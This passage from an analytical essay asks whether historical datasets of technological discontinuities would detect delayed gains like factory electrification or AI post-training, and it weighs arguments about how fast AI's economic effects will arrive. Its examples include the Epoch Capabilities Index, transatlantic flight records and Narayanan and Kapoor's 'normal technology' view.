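The other metric was the share of images that programs mislabelled in the ImageNet competition. AlexNet, a neural network entered in 2012, did much better than earlier programs but was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend rested on just two previous years of results, so it is a poor guide to what ten more years of ordinary progress would have brought. Both metrics measured performance at a fixed task, not how useful the programs were.

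### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, who had earlier suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid choosing technologies because they had discontinuities. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) started from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind. He read about 50 of these histories, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether each technology had plausibly had a discontinuity. He could therefore include technologies for which nobody had good numbers, but the results depended heavily on his judgement.

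He rated 12 of the 50 as having had a big discontinuity, 9 a medium one and 11 a small one, and thought the other 18 probably had none. The rate of big discontinuities was therefore 24 percent. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under a more thorough investigation, which would reduce the rate to 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

In nine of the 12 big cases, he placed the discontinuity after the technology began. He attributed five of those nine to a new component or a new way of making an existing product.

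| Technology | What Sempere credited | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | A new method for an old craft |
| Cars | Ford's production methods | Faster manufacture |
| Aluminium | The Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes | Cheaper production of the same metal |
| Radio | Transistors in place of vacuum tubes | Cheaper components |
| Rockets | Spinning rockets, then the de Laval nozzle | Better accuracy, then much higher efficiency |

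Cars and aluminium fit the idea of a harvest jump best, because a new method could make them quicker or cheaper to produce while the product stayed much the same. David and Wright treated Ford's assembly line as a branch of factory electrification, so the car entry also covers part of the history of electrification. Radio is less clear, because a transistor replaces a part inside the radio and could count as either a complement or an improvement to the core technology. Sempere also named an earlier candidate for radio's discontinuity, Marconi's success in developing and selling it.

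Printing is also disputed. Sempere suggested that the Chinese had developed printing for thousands of characters, and that it became far more efficient when applied to the short Latin alphabet. A reader objected that Gutenberg's method of casting type had no Chinese precedent, and that water-powered mills had made paper cheap in Europe. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong. The reader's account replaces the alphabet with cheap paper as a possible complement to printing.

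The other four late cases were aviation, petroleum, radar and the transistor. Sempere attributed these to better designs, wartime development or simply a takeoff in use. The figure of nine out of 12 also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. His dates for aviation, petroleum and printing go back to antiquity, so almost any modern breakthrough in those fields would count as late. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could as easily be counted as the start of a new technology.

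To reduce this problem, he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average time to the first big discontinuity was then 88 years, with a range of 13 to 163. These dates are rough and cover only the 11 technologies that had a big discontinuity.

### The argument over selection

The two projects' percentages apply to different stages of selection. In an online discussion of the list, one participant said that AI Impacts started with technologies people had suggested, dropped the less promising ones, then collected data on the rest and measured jumps. The 32 percent was the pass rate among technologies that reached the measuring stage, while Sempere's 24 percent was closer to the share of all technologies that would reach it.

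Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent, which matches Sempere's lower figure. The match does not confirm his figure, because he had already assumed that about a third of his big cases would pass. The participant tried to check that assumption with eight technologies that both projects examined. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to refine the estimate. If the true rate were 32 percent, two successes out of eight would be about as likely as three.

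The participant also worried that some of the categories were very broad. The robotics category, for example, contains many more inventions than the condoms category. If 2 percent of inventions cause a big jump, about a third of fields with 20 inventions would have at least one. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each. Breadth therefore does not seem to explain his result, although the groups were small and he had decided himself which categories were broad.

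Readers also questioned individual ratings. Sempere had tentatively rated the transistor a big discontinuity because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern computer chips possible. Critics replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate after their invention in 1959 as before. Their main advantage was that engineers could make them very small, but it took decades of further work to exploit this. In hindsight, it is easy to see a turning point in 1959 that no measure of value at the time would have shown.

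### Cost and performance series

Other researchers collect long records of a technology's cost or performance and study how regularly it improves, rather than looking for jumps. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The cost of solar panels, for example, fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. After adjusting for inflation, that is a drop by a factor of about 2,330.

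Their model has the form

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + m + e

where m is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and e is a random shock. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a new process cuts the cost of a product by 30 percent in one year, later forecasts start from the lower cost and continue at roughly the old rate. A harvest jump would therefore appear in this model as one unusually large shock.

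Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from various dates in the past. At each date they estimated m from the five previous yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, once the model allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

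Farmer and Lafond's data are good evidence that the cost of making things often falls steadily, but they cover a narrow range of technologies. Farmer and Lafond classed 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. They also dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had tended to rise. The sample therefore leaves out failures, as the well-known histories do.

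Measuring cost per unit can also miss changes in value. Television sets improved greatly in quality, but the data recorded only their price. Even when a product stays the same, the series covers only the cost of making it, not how well people use it. If farmers learned to grow more food with each tonne of fertilizer, the cost of producing that tonne would not change, so the series would not show their gain.

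Data series that track a technology's performance over time come closer to measuring its usefulness. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* defines performance as how well a designed object achieves its intended purpose. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) studied such measures in 28 areas of technology and found that exponential growth over time fitted all of them well.

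But progress can fit an exponential curve well and still include a jump. Suppose a technology improves by 10 percent a year for fifty years, except in one year halfway through, when its performance triples. That year's performance is more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, so it would count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all fifty years' data would still account for about 98 percent of the variation. Finding jumps therefore requires examining the individual points as well as the fit.

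Koh and Magee (2008) applied a similar approach to energy technology. They classified technologies by what they do to energy, information or matter, and grouped electric motors with engines as devices that transform energy. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *no great technological stagnation*, they wrote that the steady rates of progress made them hesitate to accept theories of clear breaks between technological eras. But people can suddenly change what they do with machines even when the machines improve steadily.

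These series also cover only a small part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report that researchers have reliable measures for just over 30 areas, which contain less than 15 percent of American patents. Each area consists of objects that serve a particular function using a particular branch of science, according to MIT News. Singh and colleagues used patent data to predict improvement rates for the thousands of other areas. These predicted rates may help compare areas, but they cannot show whether past progress in any of them was smooth. Singh and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software and clinical medicine.

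## A test of the datasets: would they register electrification or post-training?

How often someone took measurements strongly affects whether a dataset like AI Impacts' would record a delayed gain. By its rules, American factory productivity made a very large jump in the 1920s if measured once a decade, but may have made none if measured every year. AI Impacts did not study this series, but its formula is easy to apply. Post-training is harder to test because people disagree about what units to use for AI ability.

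### American manufacturing productivity

If growth changes from one steady percentage rate to another, the formula comes to

years ahead of trend = (new rate / old rate − 1) × years between measurements

Suppose productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year before a change and by 5 percent a year after it, so each year now brings ten years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years ahead of the trend, and the size of the jump depends on how often productivity is measured. With yearly figures, the first figure after the change is 9 years ahead, just short of the threshold. With figures every two years, the same change puts it 18 years ahead, which meets the threshold. With figures every ten years, it is 90 years ahead, or 88 if the growth is compounded exactly.

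The real figures for American manufacturing are close to this example. The table applies the formula to total factor productivity and output per hour of labour, for which David and Wright fitted trends.

| Measure and period used for the old trend | Old rate | New rate | Years ahead, yearly data | Years ahead, ten-year data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, 1889–1919 | 0.53% | 5.3% | 9 | 90 |
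| Total factor productivity, 1889–1909 | 0.7% | 5.3% | 7 | 66 |
| Total factor productivity, 1909–1919 | 0.2% | 5.3% | 25 | 255 |
| Output per hour, 1899–1914 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 2 | 24 |

David and Wright had no yearly figures for total factor productivity, so a researcher would have used figures about ten years apart. Compared with the thirty-year trend, these would have shown a discontinuity of about 90 years. David and Wright also cite the economist John Kendrick's estimate that productivity rose by 76 percent over the decade, which would raise the result to about 96 years, still just under the hundred that AI Impacts calls "large". The researcher would probably have called the jump robust, because nothing in the previous thirty years suggested such a gain.

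The dataset would have listed this jump under 1929, because when AI Impacts knows only that progress happened between two dates, it records the progress at the later one. A reader looking for the cause would find no great invention of 1929, since factories had probably been using electric motors for 46 years by then.

Yearly figures for output per hour would probably not have registered the same surge. An average year in the 1920s was only 2.4 years ahead of the old trend. For a score of ten years, output per hour would have had to rise about 18 percent in a single year.

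### Rules that could hide a delayed gain

The method could have registered electrification, but only if someone had chosen to measure factory productivity. One of AI Impacts' examples of how it chose metrics starts with a suggestion that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger. The researchers would look for data on the hooks' strength, their cost and the number of fish one hook could catch. The last metric measures usefulness. But the final choice of metrics "was generally fairly dependent on what data could be found", and records of a machine's power or price are usually easier to find than records of what its users achieved.

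For electric motors, the equivalent of the catch is the output of factories whose owners had rearranged the machines, but no one recorded that output separately. National productivity figures include the effect of the rearrangement, along with the effects of wages, investment and every other new machine. A researcher studying motors could reasonably have chosen to measure their efficiency or cost instead, but neither could show a gain from rearranging the machines.

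AI Impacts also generally recorded "the best known thing at each date". This suits bridge spans, because a single bridge can set the record. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses the George Washington Bridge to explain the definition of a discontinuity. The longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge added more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at that rate. A single well-designed electric factory, however, did little for national productivity, which surged only when thousands of ordinary factories changed. A list of records would have included the best factory but not this wider change.

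The results can also leave out progress that arrives late. If a field stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, AI Impacts explains, "this does not count as a discontinuity". Suppose a technology normally improves by 2 percent a year but stalls for 20 years because it lacks a complement. When the complement arrives, performance rises by 49 percent and returns to its old trend. A list of records has no entries for the stalled years, so the jump represents 20 years of progress in 20 years and counts as a discontinuity of zero years. In a yearly series, the same jump would count as a discontinuity of at least 19 years, because it comes only one year after the previous entry.

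This rule makes sense for a forecaster, since the technology ends up on its long-run trend. For someone studying complements, it removes a pure example of a delayed gain. The rule matters little for American factories, though. If productivity had kept growing at 0.7 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, it would have been only about 5 percent higher in 1919 than it actually was. Making up that shortfall would explain about a tenth of the growth in the 1920s.

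The rule that starts a new trend at the third point of faster growth matters more. In the example with yearly data, the first fast year scores 9. The second scores about 7, because the first raised the average past rate. From the third year on, 5 percent growth is the new trend, so it scores zero. After ten years, productivity is 90 years ahead of the old trend, but no discontinuity appears in the dataset.

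This rule is also reasonable, because a sensible forecaster who had seen several years of 5 percent growth would stop expecting 0.5 percent. The method measures how surprising each new figure is, given everything before it, and a lasting change in rate is surprising only at the start.

These choices would be errors only if AI Impacts had set out to measure how often technologies become more useful. Its stated aim was to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities and when they tend to arise. It deliberately looked for jumps and did not try to estimate their frequency in a well-defined group of metrics, so the dataset probably overstates how often jumps occur in measured features. It may still understate how often they occur in usefulness.

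### How much three value metrics can show

AI Impacts found no discontinuities in its three value metrics, but three metrics are too few to rule out much. If 63 percent of all value metrics contained a discontinuity, three chosen at random would still show none about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in ten contain a discontinuity, researchers would need 29 value metrics in a row without one.

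Book prices show why even these three are hard to interpret. According to Grace, the real price of books seems to have fallen sharply after the invention of the printing press, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, reportedly because paper had replaced parchment. Both falls may have been real gains, but with so short a price history, the earlier one made the later one harder to detect as unusual. Grace considered the data too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

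### Evidence against a systematic miss

Other results suggest that the dataset would register many delayed gains. Broad measures of performance had far fewer discontinuities than single features such as a ship's size. If new complements regularly caused sudden leaps in usefulness, some should have appeared in the broad measures. However, only six trends tracked broad measures, and none of them measured how a whole industry used a machine.

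Grace's rough finding was that sharp changes in growth rate coincided with discontinuities in 14 of 15 trends. This also counts against the idea that the method usually misses rate changes.

The spacing of the measurements explains part of the match. With yearly data, growth has to reach eleven times its old rate to put one measurement ten years ahead of the old trend, but with measurements ten years apart, it only has to double. Many of the older trends had long gaps between measurements, so even a modest change in rate would have produced a discontinuity.

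Some changes were also so large that the spacing of measurements hardly mattered. The record intensity of artificial light had grown by about half a percent a year before argon flashes set a new record in 1943. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90 percent a year, mainly because of lasers. At that rate, even measurements a month apart would score about ten. AI Impacts measured a large discontinuity in 1943, but Grace did not judge it robust, so it is not on the list of ten main events.

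The land speed record is an example of a missed change. Its rate of progress changed suddenly and sharply, but the new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the longer-term average. Grace found that the researchers would have counted several moderate discontinuities if they had been more willing to treat each short run of records as a separate trend.

The method therefore seems good at detecting very large changes in rate, and changes of almost any size in sparse data. It is weakest when growth speeds up by a factor of two to ten and the data are annual. The speedups in American factory productivity in the 1920s and in recent AI progress are both in this range.

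### Transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile

The dataset did record one famous delayed gain, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross. Passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years, and their owners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing in regular service. By 1909 the record was an average of about 30 miles an hour (26 knots).

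The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about that speed. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster every few years without affecting the Atlantic record. An American seaplane crossed in May 1919, but it made six stops and took 23 days, much longer than a liner.

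The following month, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours, competing for a prize that the *Daily Mail* had offered before the war. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives their speed as 106 knots, about four times the liner record, and puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend. If that trend was a straight line, this implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken 361 years, ten of which had already passed since the last record.

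Sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed appeared in the record on a single day, when aircraft had enough range to cross the Atlantic. The aeroplane was a different machine by then, so this was not strictly a harvest jump. But the extra speed didn't help with that crossing until range caught up, just as putting a motor on each machine was less useful until owners rearranged the factory floor.

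AI Impacts caught this jump partly because it had unusually good data. The liner records from 1841 to 1909 were close together and probably fairly complete, so the old trend was clear. The change also had an exact date, because each attempted flight across the ocean clearly succeeded or failed. AI Impacts counted any crossing that a person made or could have made, even if passengers could not buy a ticket. If it had measured travellers' average crossing time instead, the gain would probably have appeared later and more gradually.

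The later flight records show how quickly the method adjusts to a new trend. In 1973 the supersonic airliner Concorde crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots, almost ten times as fast as Alcock and Brown, but it was only 19 years ahead of the trend because earlier aeroplanes had already made the trend much steeper.

The intercontinental ballistic missile developed in a similar way, except that physics almost guaranteed the jump in speed. The Soviet R-7 made its first successful intercontinental flight in August 1957. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, it probably averaged about 10,000 knots, putting it about 500 years ahead of the trend. Grace estimates that the shortest time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

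A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone, and its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the furthest it can go is

range = speed² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend, the R-7 would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots. Launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, it would then have left the ground at 3,269 knots, or about 1,680 metres a second. The formula gives a range of about 290 kilometres, nowhere near enough to cross an ocean. So AI Impacts could be confident of a large discontinuity without knowing the missile's exact speed.

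Rockets had been improving for years, but the Atlantic record showed no sign of it. Grace points out that an observer could plausibly have predicted the jump by tracking rocket speeds separately. A discontinuity in one record can result from smooth progress in another, so tracking the missing complement may give more warning of a delayed gain than tracking the measure that will eventually jump.

### Post-training on Epoch's Capabilities Index

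The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, is the nearest AI equivalent of the Atlantic record. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, so Epoch AI uses overlapping results to compare models released years apart. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The first reasoning models are a good test, because their gains over earlier models came mostly from post-training. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 126.2 points in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-preview 135.8 in September 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The o1-preview model then added 5.8 points in 0.23 years. The formula gives

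5.8 / 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years ahead of trend

If GPT-4 had scored 125.8 and o1-preview 135.9, both well within the index's margin of error, o1-preview would be about 1.5 years ahead. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day with a slightly higher score, was 2.0 years ahead, so neither model comes close to being ten years ahead.

Even 1.7 years may be too high, because the past rate is uncertain. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, so a trend that starts with its release includes a long pause. The table shows the effect of using other rates.

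| Past rate, points a year | Basis | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training | 0.7 years |
| 8 | Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 0.5 years |

The estimate of 8 points comes from Epoch AI, which extended its data back to December 2021 but advised caution about scores from before 2023. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its score were at the top of that range, the record would not have risen before o1-preview, and the formula would give no usable answer.

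A jump between record-holders also mixes different companies' models. Comparing a reasoning model with its likely base isolates post-training better.

| Likely base | Reasoning model | Rise in index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | o1-preview (135.8) | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 |

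The three gains are similar. At 6 points a year, each equals a little over a year of progress, before subtracting the time between the two releases. The comparison is imperfect because two of the base models are not fully confirmed, DeepSeek-V3 was not a purely pretrained model, and each score has a margin of error of several points. But all three pairs suggest that post-training produced a one-time jump of about 7 points, which is too small for AI Impacts to count.

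### A ten-year threshold in a fast field

To be ten years ahead of the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview would have had to score about 161 when OpenAI released it in September 2024. The first model in Epoch AI's table to score that high was GPT-5.5 Pro, which was OpenAI's best model in April 2026, 19 months later. If the past rate had been 8 points a year, the required score would have been about 212, far above any in the table.

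AI Impacts used the same ten-year threshold for every field so that it could compare them. Ten years is a short time in the history of bridges, but at the end of 2024 large language models had existed for less than that. In AI, even a lead of one or two years can matter to a developer's competitors or a government preparing new rules. A threshold based on each field's usual variation would detect smaller jumps, such as the four-year lead in computer chess, but would make jumps in different fields harder to compare.

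The lasting effect of reasoning models may be on the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. If reasoning training hadn't existed, progress might have been faster than 6 points a year, because developers might have put more effort into ordinary models. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. This suggests that reasoning models did not cause all of it, although the date is estimated from so few record-holders that it could easily be a few months off.

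At 14 points a year instead of 6, AI gets 1.3 years further ahead of its old trend every year. In yearly data, no single year's gain would put it close to ten years ahead. AI Impacts' rule would also treat the faster rate as the new trend after the first few records. But comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly with Claude Fable 5, which was released two years later and scored 162.5, would show a lead of almost 9 years over the earlier trend of 3.0 points a year. With a past rate of 8, the lead would be about 2 years. As with factory productivity, the result depends on how the data are spaced and which past trend is used.

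The datasets could miss an even larger change in rate in the same way. Globaia reports that METR, which tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the rate of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's version of the index and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, the company would move only one year further ahead of its previous trend each year.

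### Does the index have meaningful units?

All of these calculations assume that a point always represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has reliable units, and compares the index to IQ. A person with an IQ of 130 probably reasons better than one with an IQ of 115, but the gap between them is not necessarily as large as the gap between 100 and 85.

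The index's zero point and unit do not affect the number of years. Moving the zero leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, and Epoch AI later rescaled the index to give it 150, but this multiplied the jump and the past yearly gain by the same factor, so the number of years stayed the same.

The spacing of the scores is a deeper problem, because it comes from an assumption. Leaving out some adjustments, Epoch AI's model has the form

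expected benchmark score = S(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between C and D into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When a is 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent represents one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent represents two. A different curve would give different gaps between the models, and Lewis notes that another curve fits the data about equally well. He thinks changing the curve would preserve the general shape of progress but might not preserve the gaps between individual models, which a test for discontinuities depends on.

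A larger change of scale would matter more. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Their index scores are 5 points apart, so between these two models the horizon doubled about every 4 points.

Suppose that usable ability doubles with every 4 points on the index. If a researcher fitted a straight line to past progress on this new scale, o1-preview would be 4.3 years ahead instead of 1.7. An exponential trend would give 1.7 years again, because taking logarithms undoes the change of scale. For the straight-line method to give a lead of ten years, ability would have to double about every 2 points. So o1-preview fails the test on any of the more ordinary scales, but its exact lead depends partly on which scale and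 trend the researcher chooses.

Lewis doubts that time horizons are the true scale for measuring progress. If they were, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He finds this absurd, and suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. But people may care about task length for its own sake. A model that can handle tasks twice as long could be worth much more to an employer, even if it is only slightly better at reasoning.

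Many new benchmarks have also appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Lewis found that these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024, by 40 percent according to Epoch AI, but METR's longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its short ones. If so, the two measures could share the same distortion, and one could not be used to confirm the other.

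Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The index is supposed to allow for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models, and his figures would also fit a real acceleration. When Epoch AI compared several measures, a combined mathematics score also accelerated, but Lewis notes that the WeirdML benchmark did not. For the test of o1-preview, the main uncertainty is whether its true lead was even smaller than the formula suggests, as it would be if the newer benchmarks favour reasoning models.

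Even a perfect scale of ability would not measure what people get from a model. Lewis believes that AI agents have already transformed software engineering, partly because a few programmers told him they no longer write code by hand. Yet METR's time horizons for the models that brought about this change stayed on the existing trend. He suggests that earlier models may have been good enough, and that products and working habits took time to catch up. If he is right, programmers have experienced something close to a harvest jump that does not appear in the time horizon data.

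## Arguments over whether the historical lags carry over to AI

Programmers seem to have needed time to change their habits even after AI models were good enough to write most of their code. That resembles the delay in American factories, but post-training resembles the factories' history in a quite different way. How long a delay to expect and how sudden the gains will be depend on which part of AI corresponds to the electric motor.

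### Two ways to map the analogy

In the laboratory version of the comparison, the pretrained model corresponds to the motor, and post-training, which makes the model useful, corresponds to unit drive. In the workplace version, the finished model that a developer sells corresponds to the motor, and a firm that has reorganized its work around that model corresponds to unit drive.

| | Laboratory version | Workplace version |
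|---|---|---|
| Core technology | Pretrained model | Post-trained model |
| Complement | Post-training | Reorganized work |
| Who supplies the complement | A few AI developers | Every firm that uses AI |
| Expected lag | Weeks or months | Years or decades |
| Expected shape of the gains | Jumps when developers release models | Jumps in single firms, which add up to gradual growth or a broad surge |

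Both versions can be right, because one delay can follow the other. If a developer needs three months to post-train a model and a customer then needs five years to reorganize, cutting post-training to three weeks would shorten the total wait by less than 4 percent.

The two versions differ on how soon a laboratory breakthrough becomes useful to everyone else. In the laboratory version, post-training is the main complement, so a jump in ability soon becomes usable value. In the workplace version, the main complement is reorganized work, so the same jump mostly adds to abilities that customers are not yet using. The evidence from models largely fits the laboratory version, since reasoning training produced about a year's worth of progress within months. But firms use AI widely and report little profit from it, which fits the workplace version better.

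### Causes of delay inside an AI laboratory

Most of the things that slowed factories hardly affect a company that owns its model. Factory owners had already paid for walls, shafts and an engine that still worked, which discouraged them from reorganizing. An AI developer can replace one file of weights with another, and its existing computers can usually run the new model. The developer has also spent heavily on pretraining, which gives it a reason to keep using an old base model, as SemiAnalysis claims OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But keeping the old base encourages the developer to improve it through post-training.

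The developer also avoids the mutual waiting that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. In the earlier example, a company that owned both the motor business and the factory would spend 20 and collect 30 without waiting for another firm. It would go ahead even if the redesign cost 14, which was too much for the separate factory owner. An AI developer is in this position for post-training because it improves its own model and then supplies the result to every customer.

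Skilled people are scarce in AI laboratories too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and resources to apply its newest training methods to GPT-4.5. But one team's work serves all of a laboratory's customers, while every factory needed its own design. Regulation also matters less at this stage, because developers generally don't need outside approval to retrain a model and test it internally. Rules or safety concerns can still delay its release.

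The remaining source of delay is the time it takes to think of a complement. A laboratory can apply a known method in weeks, but inventing one can take longer. Chain-of-thought prompting needed no training, yet it appeared 20 months after GPT-3. The short lags predicted by the laboratory version therefore apply only to methods that somebody has already invented.

### The same causes among the laboratory's customers

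Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that customers will adapt about as slowly as factories did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. All three can transform society, but people and institutions determine how quickly. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product, and in diffusion, its use spreads through society, which may require new kinds of organization and new laws. They think methods can improve suddenly but cannot have sudden economic effects, because the later stages take time.

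AI customers have something like a factory's old plant in their existing software, records and procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the systems that recommend posts on social media. These have a machine learning model at their core, but the rest can run to around a million lines of code, which a better model does not replace. Still, a firm can try a new system alongside the old one without rebuilding its premises, so this obstacle is probably smaller than it was for factory owners.

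The need to invent new ways of organizing work carries over more fully. Much of what an organization knows is in its employees' heads, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect each industry, and sometimes each firm, to learn separately how to use AI. Privacy rules and fear of exposing data limit how much firms can learn from one another. In a July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added that electric utilities were never responsible for reorganizing factories, and that AI companies cannot reorganize work by themselves either.

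The history is less clear-cut on that point, since Detroit Edison designed its customers' installations in order to sell more electricity. AI developers have a similar incentive to help with redesign. AI can also supply some of the scarce skill, by explaining how to use it or by writing the software that connects it to a firm's older systems, whereas an electric motor could not help plan a factory. The time this saves will depend on how much of the necessary knowledge people have written down.

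Safety and regulation slow customers more than they slow laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They take this as evidence that adoption lags far behind invention. But the older methods may predict human behaviour about as well as newer ones, in which case adopting the newer ones sooner would have brought little gain.

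Their example from medicine is more persuasive. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A slower rollout can catch such mistakes. But regulation can also help a technology spread, as state regulation of American utilities did with electricity.

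Another major cause of the old delay, the decades factories waited for cheap power to reach them, has almost no counterpart in AI. A firm with an internet connection can often use a new model on the day of its release. In a keynote, Narayanan attributes the 40 years that electrification took to the work of reorganizing factories. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that much of the national delay came from waiting for power lines, the part that carries over to AI is considerably shorter than 40 years. Some delay still carries over, because many factories that had motors by 1919 had not yet rearranged their machines.

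The argument for slow diffusion also does not apply equally to everyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for an organization to adopt it. They base their case against panic over misuse on society's defences instead. New firms with few established procedures may also adapt quickly, as new cotton mills did. The longest lags should therefore be in large, old or closely regulated organizations.

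### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to their position as models have improved. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they summarize one from May 2025 as arguing that no threshold of ability will bring sudden impacts. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026, according to their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

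In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan divided the process into better models, better products, early adoption and structural adaptation. He said that structural adaptation takes decades and had not really begun even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. He said the framework holds unless a future discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human help.

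In September 2026 Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its AI research its models had automated. He pointed out that many software teams already had AI write nearly all of their code and released software moderately faster, but the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects that even automating every task people can specify would bring no discontinuity, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

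The software evidence is useful but covers only about a year, so it is consistent with a lag of either three years or thirty. His argument depends on humans continuing to do the work between tasks. In the simplified model of coding used earlier, output reached only 1.24 when coding rose to 2.8 and the surrounding human work stayed at 1. If AI also took over enough of that work to raise it to 1.5, output would be 1.8, and if the surrounding work rose to 2.8, output would be 2.8. Because the scarcer input limits output, the gains would come suddenly only if AI suddenly became able to do the remaining human work.

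### Unhobbling and the drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks something like this could happen. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that obvious limitations prevent models from using large abilities they already have. He called removing these limitations "unhobbling". His examples included learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, surrounding software and a longer working memory. On a set of multi-step tasks from the testing organization METR, the pretrained GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time and the version OpenAI released 20 percent. Further post-training, tools and better software raised this to nearly 40 percent.

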